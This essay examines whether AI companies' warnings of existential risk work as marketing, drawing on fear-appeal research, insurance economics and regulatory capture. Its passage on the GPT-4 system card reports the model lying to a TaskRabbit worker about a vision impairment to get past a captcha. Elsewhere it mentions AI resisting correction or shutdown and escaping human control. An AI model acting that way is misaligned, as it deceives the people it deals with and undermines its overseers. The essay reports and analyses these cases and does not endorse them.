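# Are warnings of existential risk a form of marketing? Fear, the demand for protection and the case of AI

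## What does it mean to call a risk warning marketing?

Some of the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also warn that it could end in catastrophe, including human extinction. Sceptics call these warnings marketing because, they say, the fear helps to sell a product, policy or institution that promises protection. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made this charge about a new model from his competitor Anthropic in *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026), a 21 April episode of the podcast Core Memory. He said it was "clearly incredible marketing" to tell people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on their heads, and then to offer them a shelter for $100 million, but only if you pick them as a customer.

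The bomb was Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April but chose not to release to the general public. Anthropic was concerned about the model's skill at breaking into software. The company said Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase among the reported early testers, and adds that outsiders could not yet check Anthropic's claims.

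Altman said that some of the danger was real and that there would be "legitimate safety concerns". He objected to people who had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group and who found fear an effective way to justify it. His image fits that reading, because a shelter is needed only if the bomb exists, which makes the seller in his story closer to a man running a protection racket than to a hoaxer.

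Altman had a commercial interest too. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, a column from the same month whose author discloses a fiancé at Anthropic, describes both firms as heading for possible stock-market listings, with Anthropic reporting annualised revenue of $30 billion against OpenAI's $25 billion. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had just sent staff a memo that accused Anthropic of building its story on fear and promised that "our positive message will win over time". Altman had also given such warnings himself. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. By October 2026 his emphasis had changed.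 *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him saying that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, and that he and Anthropic still differed on regulation. His remark about Mythos could still be right, since a competitor may recognise a sales tactic sooner than anybody else. But if a commercial interest is enough to discredit a warning, Altman's accusation is discredited for the same reason.

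### Existential risk, fear appeals and FUD

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he distinguished "endurable" disasters, from which the victims can recover, from "terminal" ones, which kill or permanently cripple them. For a single person, death and a life sentence are both terminal. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), then Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, suggested that it is sometimes better to say "extinction risk", which everyone understands.

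Most of the public argument about AI concerns extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two routes to it. People could misuse AI or have an accident with it, for example by designing a deadly pathogen with its help. Alternatively, an AI system far more capable than humans could pursue goals that conflict with human survival and resist attempts to correct it or switch it off. The break-ins that Anthropic feared from Mythos would be harmful but, in Bostrom's terms, endurable. Altman's remark was therefore about a fairly ordinary warning from a company that also gives existential ones, and quoting it against talk of extinction stretches its meaning.

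A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to move people towards a recommended response. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* describes the usual form as a warning that something very bad will happen to you if you do not do as we recommend (buy, vote, believe, stop). An old television advert showed shadowy hitchhikers while a jingle told drivers never to pick up a stranger but to pick up Prestone anti-freeze. Campaigns against drink-driving have the same form, and drink-driving does kill people, so a message can be a fear appeal whether or not the threat is real. Logicians use "appeal to fear" more narrowly, for the fallacy of offering two possibilities and concluding that one must be true because the other is frightening.

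The responses recommended for AI risk vary. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In April 2026 Anthropic offered selected companies early access to Mythos so that they could prepare their defences. Of the two, only Anthropic offered its own product as the remedy.

FUD, short for fear, uncertainty and doubt, is a sales tactic that spreads vague worries to steer buyers. According to the entry *FUD* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, the computer designer Gene Amdahl defined the term after he left IBM to found his own company. He complained that IBM's sales staff were instilling these feelings in customers who might otherwise have bought from him. They promised good things to buyers who stayed with IBM and hinted that competitors' machines had a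 bleak future.

Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, applies the word to AI companies but has to stretch its meaning, because these companies cast doubt on their own products and not on a rival's. On this account, the tactic has evolved. By stressing how dangerous its model is, a company presents itself as the only one fit to build such models and shape the rules for them. Kherroubi Garcia's examples include Altman's company, OpenAI, which refused in 2019 to release GPT-2, an early language model. The comparison with IBM is weakest on vagueness, because a customer cannot check an ominous hint, whereas browser makers can confirm or refute a claim that somebody has found flaws in every major browser.

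One reason a company might warn about its own product is that its leaders feared the technology before they sold it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 62-page record of a debate in October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. Amodei did not work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said publicly that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and that he hoped they would cooperate. People with this history usually justify building AI by saying that others will build it anyway, so cautious developers should be among the leaders. Sceptics respond that the warnings make the product sound powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, writes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation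 can surely handle your email.

### Four versions of the claim

People who call a warning marketing may mean any of four things. They may mean that the speakers do not believe their own warnings (the sincerity version), or that the warnings bring the speakers money, power or attention, whatever they believe (the benefit version). They may mean that the danger is unreal or greatly exaggerated (the falsity version), or that the warnings draw attention away from harms happening now (the distraction version). Critics often switch between these meanings within a paragraph, but any one of them can be true while the others are false. For example, a seller of storm shutters in a coastal town benefits from warning about storms, but may believe the warnings and be right about the danger.

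Suppose the seller thinks the hurricane forecast is nonsense but repeats it to every customer, and the hurricane comes. The sincerity version is true of this seller, even though the warning was right. The evidence about sincerity is what speakers say in private, what they said before they had anything to sell, and what they give up for their stated belief. The 2013 debate is strong evidence of this sort against the sincerity version in Amodei's case. So is the conduct of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and, by Alexander's account, likely gave up millions of dollars in equity. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

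Serazio replied to Coxon that a warning can be both alarm and advertisement, "intentional or not". This is the benefit version of the claim, and it would be true of an honest shutter seller who believes the forecast, turns out to be right, and has his best month of sales in years. The speaker doesn't have to work in the industry. When the historian Yuval Noah Harari retells frightening anecdotes about AI to an audience at Davos, the industry gets what Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) calls "the best advertising money can’t buy".

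A company's paid advertisements are an obvious place to look for evidence of the benefit version. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, describes a commercial in which Anthropic talks of asking the "hard questions" about AI and alludes to the possibility that it kills everyone. Somebody at Anthropic presumably thought the theme would do the brand some good. Whether warnings actually bring in money is harder to establish, because one has to know what would have happened without them. Investment in generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion, in a period full of warnings. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings caused the rise, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the worry. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so this side of the argument has its interests as well.)

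In the falsity version, calling a warning marketing means that it is false, and the speaker's motives have little bearing on whether it is. A neighbour who spends an unpaid weekend warning the street about a hurricane that then turns out to sea is sincere and gains nothing, but is wrong. The relevant evidence concerns what AI systems can do and are likely to do, and it comes from tests, incidents, and arguments that survive criticism. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna dismiss p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, as a number based on fantasy rather than data.

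*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a more testable argument. The argument is that in sixty years nobody has seen AI improve itself recursively or work strategically against its makers, and that this should lower our estimate of the chance of a catastrophe soon. Most of those sixty years are weak evidence, though, because the machines of the time could not have done either. The argument dates from December 2025, and any well-documented case since then counts against it.

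In the distraction version, the hurricane is real, but the town spends its whole budget on shutters while lead pipes go on poisoning its children. Bender and Hanna illustrate such existing harms with the story of Robert Williams. Detroit police arrested him in front of his two young daughters in January 2020 because a face-matching system had wrongly paired his driving-licence photo with footage of a thief. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether existential warnings draw individuals' attention away from immediate harms. They ran three survey experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Depending on the study, they then rated AI's capability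 to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

The doomsday headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants still rated as more likely than extinction. In the second study, the rated impact of immediate harms did fall by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, but the larger third study did not reproduce the drop. These results count against the claim that existential warnings distract newspaper readers from immediate harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Warnings could still distract institutions,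 since a ministry's staff is limited in a way that a reader's capacity for worry may not be. Testing that claim would require tracking budgets, hearings and bills.

### Who makes the claim

Academic critics of the industry, such as Hanna and Bender in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, combine the falsity and distraction versions. They say that the danger of extinction is imaginary and that talk of it distracts regulators from discrimination, wage theft and surveillance. Rival executives tend to use the benefit version, as do advocates of open-source AI, who want developers to publish their models for anyone to run. They either put it as Altman did or allege regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they should restrain. Politicians who oppose regulation, and policy writers who side with them, complain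 of threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports.

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* makes that last complaint, while granting that many critics of AI make levelheaded arguments. It objects to the extreme measures that frightened policymakers might take to curb or halt technological progress. Hanna and Bender, who also think talk of extinction is hype, want policymakers to do more about the companies, starting with the harms their products already cause.

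## How does fear create demand for protection?

A frightened person may look for safety in a product or a new law, or may stop reading the news. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested which frightening messages lead people to act on a danger and which lead them to look away. Their findings matter to the claim that warnings are marketing, because fear can win the speaker a customer only if it turns into demand for what the speaker offers.

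### Threat and efficacy

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 and revised it in 1983. According to the theory, people who hear a warning appraise both the threat and their ability to cope with it. In the threat appraisal, they judge how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to reach them (susceptibility). In the coping appraisal, they judge whether the recommended response works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy), and weigh this against the cost and trouble. A homeowner who hears a hurricane warning will buy storm shutters if she thinks that the hurricane could wreck her house, that it will probably hit her town, that shutters keep the wind out, and that she can afford them and put them up in time. In the 1975 version, Rogers multiplied severity, probability and response efficacy together, so a person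 who put any of them at zero would have no motivation to protect herself.

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, built on this work in 1992 with the extended parallel process model, which she designed partly to explain why fear appeals fail. In her model, people first judge the threat, and if it seems small or remote they ignore the message without considering the remedy. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and then consider the remedy. Those who believe that it works and that they can carry it out try to control the danger. The others remain afraid and try to control their fear instead. They may turn off the radio, decide that the forecasters exaggerate, or get angry at what they see as an attempt to manipulate them.

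Both theories imply that a frightening message needs a credible remedy. A public health campaign against HIV recommends condoms that somebody else makes, whereas a company that sells protection supplies the efficacy half of the message by promising that its own product averts the danger. The company can often leave the frightening half to others. In a week when every news bulletin describes hurricanes, a shutter company can spend its whole advert on how strong its shutters are and how quickly they go up. Customers have to check the two halves separately, because a real risk of hurricanes doesn't mean the shutters will work.

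### What the experiments found

In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The experiments compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards what the message recommended by 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people who received the frightening message ended up more persuaded than the average person in the comparison group. With no effect, that figure would be 50%. The effect was modest and varied a great deal between experiments.

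Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages with a statement about efficacy had twice the effect of messages without one (0.43 against 0.21). The effect was also 0.43 for messages that recommended a single action, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for those that recommended a repeated effort, such as exercise. Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility had an effect of 0.39, compared with 0.12 for messages that stressed neither. However, in the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones.

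A purchase fits this pattern well because it is often a single act and the seller can promise that the product works. But the pattern comes from comparing different experiments, and the messages with efficacy statements may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired on average. Even messages without an efficacy statement had some effect, which counts against the view that fear persuades only when paired with a remedy. In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) objected that fear appeals change behaviour only in specific, rare circumstances, and that people who doubt their ability to cope react defensively. Malouff's commentary, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* (2018), summarises their argument that no convincing experiment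 shows fear appeals change health behaviour in people without high self-efficacy, and that smokers, a common target of such appeals, have low self-efficacy for quitting.

White and Albarracín replied in another commentary that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. By the end of the exchange, both sides agreed that a fear appeal has at best a small effect on people who doubt they can act, unless something else raises their confidence. They still disagreed about whether the effect on these people is weak, absent or harmful.

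*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated two kinds of efficacy: whether the remedy works and whether the listener can carry it out. It counted only effects on intentions and behaviour, and found an average effect of 0.31 across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Messages with an assurance that the remedy works had an average effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages without one. Assurances that the listener could carry out the remedy made no measurable difference (0.29 with them, 0.31 without). If this is right, the more persuasive assurance to add to a threat is that the product works, which any seller would claim anyway.

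The later meta-analysis does not independently confirm the earlier one, however. The two share many experiments, and Albarracín is an author of both and of the reply to Kok. Only one of the 84 papers in the later analysis varied self-efficacy on its own, so the argument about people with little confidence remains open.

Intentions are also easier to change than actions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured what people did, and in that study a frightening flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many got the vaccine.

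Hardly any of this research bears on speakers who profit from the fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that a company might persuade less well than a respected public institution or a close friend, but most experiments gave too little detail about the source to test this. A few of the experiments they collected varied the speaker's credibility, with mixed results. Credible speakers persuaded much better than less credible ones in a 1975 experiment by Fukada, but slightly worse in a 2008 experiment by de Hoog and colleagues.

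Another of Fukada's experiments comes close to testing what happens when someone calls a warning "marketing". The message had an effect of 0.58 on participants who learned beforehand that it would try to persuade them, against 0.99 on those with no forewarning. But the effect was 1.10 among participants who had also learned the topic in advance, and each comparison involved only 76 people, so this is at most weak evidence that forewarning reduces a message's effect.

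### The most that protection is worth

The most a buyer should pay for protection is the fall in probability that it brings, multiplied by the loss:

price ceiling = (probability without protection − probability with protection) × loss

Suppose that a bank would lose $10 billion in a successful attack on its computers, and that a security product halves the chance of one. If the bank believes the chance is 1%, the product cuts it to 0.5%, so the bank would pay at most 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million. If somebody persuades the bank that the chance is 5%, the product cuts it to 2.5% and the bank would pay up to $250 million, although neither the product nor the true risk has changed. At $100 million, the figure Altman imagined for a bomb shelter, the bank would buy the product only if it believed the chance of a successful attack was above 2%.

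The arithmetic is the same if 5% is the correct figure. A bank that wrongly believes the figure is 1% will turn down protection worth $250 million to it. A warning that corrects the mistake leaves the bank $150 million better off on average, after it pays the $100 million for protection.

The rule is a simplification. A bank that would go bankrupt after losing $10 billion may sensibly pay more than the rule implies, just as households pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. The price may also be lower than the most a buyer would sensibly pay. If five firms offer equally good protection, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of providing it, however frightened the customers are. A seller gains most from fear when buyers also believe that nobody else can protect them.

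### When people ignore the odds

Real buyers often break this rule. In 1993 Eric Johnson, John Hershey, Jacqueline Meszaros and Howard Kunreuther published experiments in which people said what they would pay for hypothetical insurance policies. People offered more for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause, although the second policy includes terrorism and so cannot be worth less. They made the same mistake with hospital insurance, offering more for cover against "any disease or accident" than for cover "for any reason". A likely explanation is that a named danger brings particular scenes to mind, while "any reason" does not. A seller of protection may therefore earn more by naming one frightening cause and leaving out the others.

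In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) describes a related mistake, in which people focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. His clearest evidence comes from the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome and say what they would pay to avoid it. When the outcome was a $20 penalty, the median offer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When it was a short, painful electric shock, the offers were $7 and $10. If payments should be proportional to the risk, someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock should pay about ten cents to avoid a 1% chance of one, so $7 is roughly seventy times too much. People also overpaid to avoid a 1% chance of the $20 penalty, but $1 is only about five times the expected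 loss of twenty cents.

Sunstein ran his own experiment, asking about a hundred law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Half read a plain description, and their median offer was $25 for a risk of one in a million and $100 for a risk of one in 100,000. The other half read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful and ate away at the internal organs, and their median offer was $100 for either risk. At one in a million, the gruesome description therefore raised the median offer as much as a tenfold increase in risk did with the plain description.

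The groups were small and the students chose from a short list of amounts, so a few answers could move the medians a lot. The averages show a weaker pattern. When the risk was ten times higher, the average offer nearly tripled among students who had read the plain description and rose by about 80% among those who had read the vivid one.

Because of probability neglect, a seller may be able to raise the price by describing the harm vividly, without making any claim about the odds. That is easier than persuading the bank that its risk is 5% and not 1%, which takes evidence or at least an argument. But all these offers were hypothetical, and Sunstein expects markets to dampen the effect because some buyers do pay attention to the odds. He is more worried about the public's demand for government action, where strong emotion can lead to extensive regulation of a remote risk. On this view, fear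 is less likely to sway a bank with its own security department than a legislature in the week after a disaster.

People also make the opposite mistake and treat a small risk as if it were zero. Kunreuther and Pauly (2012), in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, describe how American insurers before September 2001 included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies for almost no extra premium. Insurers continued to do so after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, which killed six people and caused $725 million of insured damage. Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that both buyers and insurers disregarded any risk below some threshold of concern. The attacks of 11 September caused about $40 billion in insured losses. Insurers then excluded terrorism from many policies and charged very high prices for separate cover, when they would sell it at all, and customers bought much less protection.

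So fear can shrink a market for protection if the sellers are afraid too. The episode also complicates the idea that warnings about small risks exploit a weakness, because people may need a warning to consider such risks at all. Anyone who told insurers in 2000 to start charging for terrorism would have been right, but would have sounded as if they wanted an excuse to raise prices.

### Protectors and racketeers

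The price ceiling is the same wherever the danger comes from, but most people would judge the seller differently if he had caused it. The sociologist Charles Tilly drew this distinction in a 1985 essay, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*. A legitimate protector, in his account, supplies a shield that people need but has little control over whether the danger appears, and he is especially legitimate if he charges no more than his competitors. A racketeer produces the danger and also sells the shield against it. The shutter seller is therefore a protector, while a gangster who sells a shopkeeper safety from a fire that he would otherwise start himself is a racketeer, even though his warning about the fire is accurate. Tilly argued that governments run a protection racket to the extent that the threats they protect their citizens from are imaginary or result from the governments'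 own activities.

An AI company that sells defences against what AI can do fits neither description neatly. Unlike a shutter seller, it makes the kind of system it warns about. But such companies usually justify building these systems by saying that others will build them anyway. In Tilly's terms, they are claiming to have little control over whether the danger appears. This claim is more believable from a company that follows its rivals than from one that leads them, because the leader may make the danger arrive sooner, even if it would have come eventually.

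In the case of Mythos, the security flaws were already in other companies' software, and Anthropic built a system that could find them quickly. Anthropic's share of the danger therefore depends on how soon somebody else would have built a similar system.

### From personal health to human extinction

Nearly all the experiments on fear appeals concern things that individuals can do for themselves. Of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could classify, 202 were about health and 43 were not. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis the effect was 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for messages about the environment, where one person's efforts also make little difference to the outcome. (Tannenbaum and colleagues, who counted attitudes as well, put environmental and social topics at 0.24.)

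Two old experiments in the Tannenbaum collection give conflicting hints about how people might respond to a larger or less familiar threat. In 1965 Powell warned different listeners of harm to themselves, their families or the nation. The threat to the family had a large effect (0.84) and the threat to the nation had almost none (0.01), though each comparison involved fewer than thirty people. In 1974 Smart and Fejer found that frightening messages about marijuana did slightly worse than no message, while a message about a fictional drug had a very large effect (1.66). People could compare the warning about marijuana with their own or their friends' experience, but nobody had any experience of the fictional drug. Extinction resembles the threat to the nation because it is too big to feel personal, but it also resembles the fictional drug because no listener has lived through it.

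The two appraisals should still apply. Witte's model predicts that listeners who believe AI may kill everyone, but can think of nothing useful to do about it, will respond with denial, avoidance and irritation at the messenger. Some people may therefore call the warnings marketing because they find the thought comforting. That motive would not be evidence against the charge, but it would mean that disbelief is not always a sign of careful thought. The model also suggests that people who warn of extinction will persuade more listeners if they offer a response that seems likely to work, whether or not they gain from that response.

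A household that subscribes to a careful company's chatbot becomes no safer from extinction than its neighbours. A bank can buy its own protection against break-ins, but nobody can buy private protection from an event that kills everyone. The subscription reduces the probability of extinction by practically nothing, so the price ceiling is practically zero, however large the loss. Warnings of extinction are therefore a poor way to sell protection to ordinary customers, even if they help to sell AI in some other way.

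Governments and large donors are different too, because their decisions might change the probability for everyone. The size of the loss can then outweigh everything else in the formula. If a government valued each of eight billion lives at $1 million, a measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth up to $8 billion. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the rule that held the bank to $50 million puts almost no limit on what a frightened government might agree to pay.

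## What do sceptics say AI companies gain from warning about their own products?

A chatbot subscription cannot protect its buyer from extinction, so sceptics who call extinction warnings a sales pitch have to explain how else the companies benefit. They name investment, high prices for restricted products, a reputation for competence, rules that burden rivals, free publicity, and cover for harms that AI already causes. Each alleged gain depends on a chain of causes that starts with the warning, and most of these chains include a step with little evidence behind it.

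### Danger as proof of power

Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that when insiders say their product could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is maximally important and demands unprecedented investment. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and supporter of open-source AI, writes that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, because a technology able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Serazio notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both aiming for trillion-dollar stock-market listings, and asks what could be more powerful than an extinction-level technology.

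A company could also say directly that its product is powerful, for example by promising that it will cure diseases. Sceptics can reply that people discount a seller's boasts but tend to believe an admission that seems to hurt the seller. If so, warnings should work less well as marketing as more investors come to see them as boasts.

Investors also have to think the danger is good for profits. Suppose an investor believes there is a 10% chance that AI will soon do most human work, and that a leading AI company would be worth $5 trillion if it does and nothing if it doesn't. He would value the company at $500 billion today. After hearing the company's warnings, he thinks the chance is 20%, but also that an AI this powerful has a 10% chance of killing everyone. His valuation rises to $900 billion (20% × 90% × $5 trillion), because the higher chance of powerful AI raises the price far more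 than the risk of death lowers it. If he also comes to expect a 50% chance that an alarmed government will halt the technology, his valuation falls to $450 billion, which is less than before the warnings.

People inside the companies gain when the shares are worth more. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI let current and former employees sell up to $30 million of shares each. More than 600 people did so and made $6.6 billion in total, or about $11 million each. It is unknown whether the warnings raised the share price. Swoboda and colleagues point out that not every warning describes a technology worth trillions. Some researchers worry that people could use existing language models and biological design tools to make weapons, which does not require an all-powerful machine.

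### Restricted access and the careful guardian

A company that calls a model too dangerous for general release can still sell it to a few chosen customers at a high price. Altman alleged something like this in his joke about the $100 million bomb shelter. But restricting sales pays only if the higher price makes up for the lost customers. Fifty customers at Altman's imaginary price would bring in $5 billion.

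The podcast host Robert Wiblin argued that Anthropic gave up far more than that by holding back Mythos, because the model would likely have pushed the company's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype* objects that Wiblin overlooked the possibility that Mythos was not ready and Anthropic published its claims early to build anticipation. If Wiblin was right and the lost revenue was, say, $200 billion a year, each month of delay cost Anthropic about $17 billion, whereas the delay cost nothing if the model was not yet ready to sell.

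Outside companies were reportedly testing Mythos in April, so it was at least usable. But a model can serve a few dozen customers and still be too expensive or unreliable for millions. To settle the question, an outsider would need to know how much computing capacity Anthropic had and what the model cost to run.

Warnings may also make a company look like the only one that can be trusted with AI. Ng parodies the pitch as "Unlike the dangerous AI products of my competitors, mine will be safe!" A customer who accepts this has to believe both that AI is dangerous and that this company has its own AI under control. But the more openly a company admits that nobody knows how to control very advanced AI, the less credibly it can promise to control its own.

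In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls such warnings "doom trolling". He had in mind a report that Anthropic published in June 2026 about AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. He compares it to Ford publishing a slick paper that says its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it while "less cautious" car makers exist. Newport argues that companies that believe their warnings must stop at once and use all their resources to stop the other laboratories too. If they don't believe them, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

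The comparison with Ford leaves out the companies' usual defence, that others would build the dangerous system anyway. Newport partly answers this with his first option, because he wants the company to try to stop its rivals as well. If stopping alone would not remove the danger, a company should at least ask for rules that bind everyone, including itself. But sceptics count those rules as another gain for the company.

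### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations. Surprisingly, the industries affected did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared that he would get rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut down their competitors for a day.

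The model predicts that a regulation will last when both moral campaigners and profiteers want it. The campaigners supply a public reason for it, and the profiteers supply money and political effort. Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that profiteers care more about the details of a rule than its principle. For example, a bootlegger wants a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but not on drinking it.

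Yandle's best example is a 1977 amendment to American air-pollution law. It required every new coal-fired power station to install costly scrubbers, which clean the exhaust. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did groups tied to the high-sulphur coal of the eastern states. Cleaner western coal lost much of its advantage, since stations that burned it had to buy scrubbers too.

In the 1990s, restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company with its own land, had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres. But lumber prices soared, so the company gained from the restrictions whether or not the owl needed protection. Its first-quarter profit in 1992 rose 81% to $86.6 million.

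Yandle applied the model to AI in *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published in Reason. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI systems, with the power to revoke licences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also argued for licences, and Google recommended regulation in more general terms. In Yandle's reading, Altman was both Baptist and bootlegger. He appealed to the survival of humanity, but a licensing system could shelter OpenAI from later competitors and let it help write the standards they would have to meet. Yandle allows that Altman may have been altruistic and asks "who can know?" R Street, a free-market think tank, likewise notes that such alliances need not be cynical.

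A licensing requirement helps large companies because much of the cost of complying is the same for every company. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $30 billion spends less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would have to spend twice its revenue. Ng accuses companies that train large models of pushing for burdens on competitors, including those that publish their models openly. He adds that people can also profit by building businesses that help AI developers comply, and alleges that a prominent backer of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, had such a conflict of interest.

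Yandle's point about details makes this chain easier to test than the others. A company that wants protection from competitors should favour rules that impose high fixed costs, exempt existing models and set standards based on its own methods. It should dislike rules that apply only above a certain size. SB 1047 focused on the largest models, which leading companies build and most start-ups do not, so it is a poor example of a rule that protects those companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, citing among other concerns the burden on California's AI companies. Warnings of extinction can support either kind of rule, but the companies' lobbying shows which kind they want.

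### Publicity, and the critics who supply it

Sceptics say that frightening claims win AI companies publicity. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, says that companies would pay a high price for a tenth of the coverage AI insiders receive. In September and October 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, spoke of a 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within about a decade. Jones complains that journalists repeated such figures and seldom asked for evidence. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of escaping AI agents attract press coverage and impress potential investors.

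Nobody has to plan this. Ng says he has seen people start with mild statements about danger, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist over time. Once they have taken a public position, they also feel obliged to stay consistent. Someone who goes through this process believes their own warnings. Ng also cautions that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he would rather argue about a policy's effects.

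The documents that companies publish about their own tests can also lead to news stories. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's training, failures and tests, described how the model hired a human through the site TaskRabbit to get past a captcha, a visual puzzle meant to keep robots out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine compared the card with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The transcripts included prompts from the researchers that the card didn't mention. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human, given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and operated the site for it. When it lost track of the task, they reminded it that the worker could solve captchas.

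The omission made GPT-4 look more independent than it was. Quanta says companies volunteer such stories because they are good advertising, but the omission alone doesn't establish that motive, since a careless summary would have had the same result. (Quanta's own essay first misdescribed how the humans had intervened, and the magazine corrected it on 14 April 2026.) GPT-4 did come up with the false excuse about poor eyesight itself. Against the idea of fear as advertising, Quanta also argues that an AI with a real will of its own would be a worse product, because it would not happily work for its owner 24 hours a day.

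Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, calls criticism that spreads a company's claims "criti-hype". Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the term to talk of AI catastrophe. Vinsel mainly faults critics, who accept a company's inflated account of what its technology can do, change the promise into a threat, and pass it on. Suppose an advertising company boasts that its software can make people buy anything, and a critic who sincerely dislikes the company denounces it for controlling people's minds. A shop owner who reads the article may conclude that the adverts work and buy some, in which case the critic has given the company free publicity.

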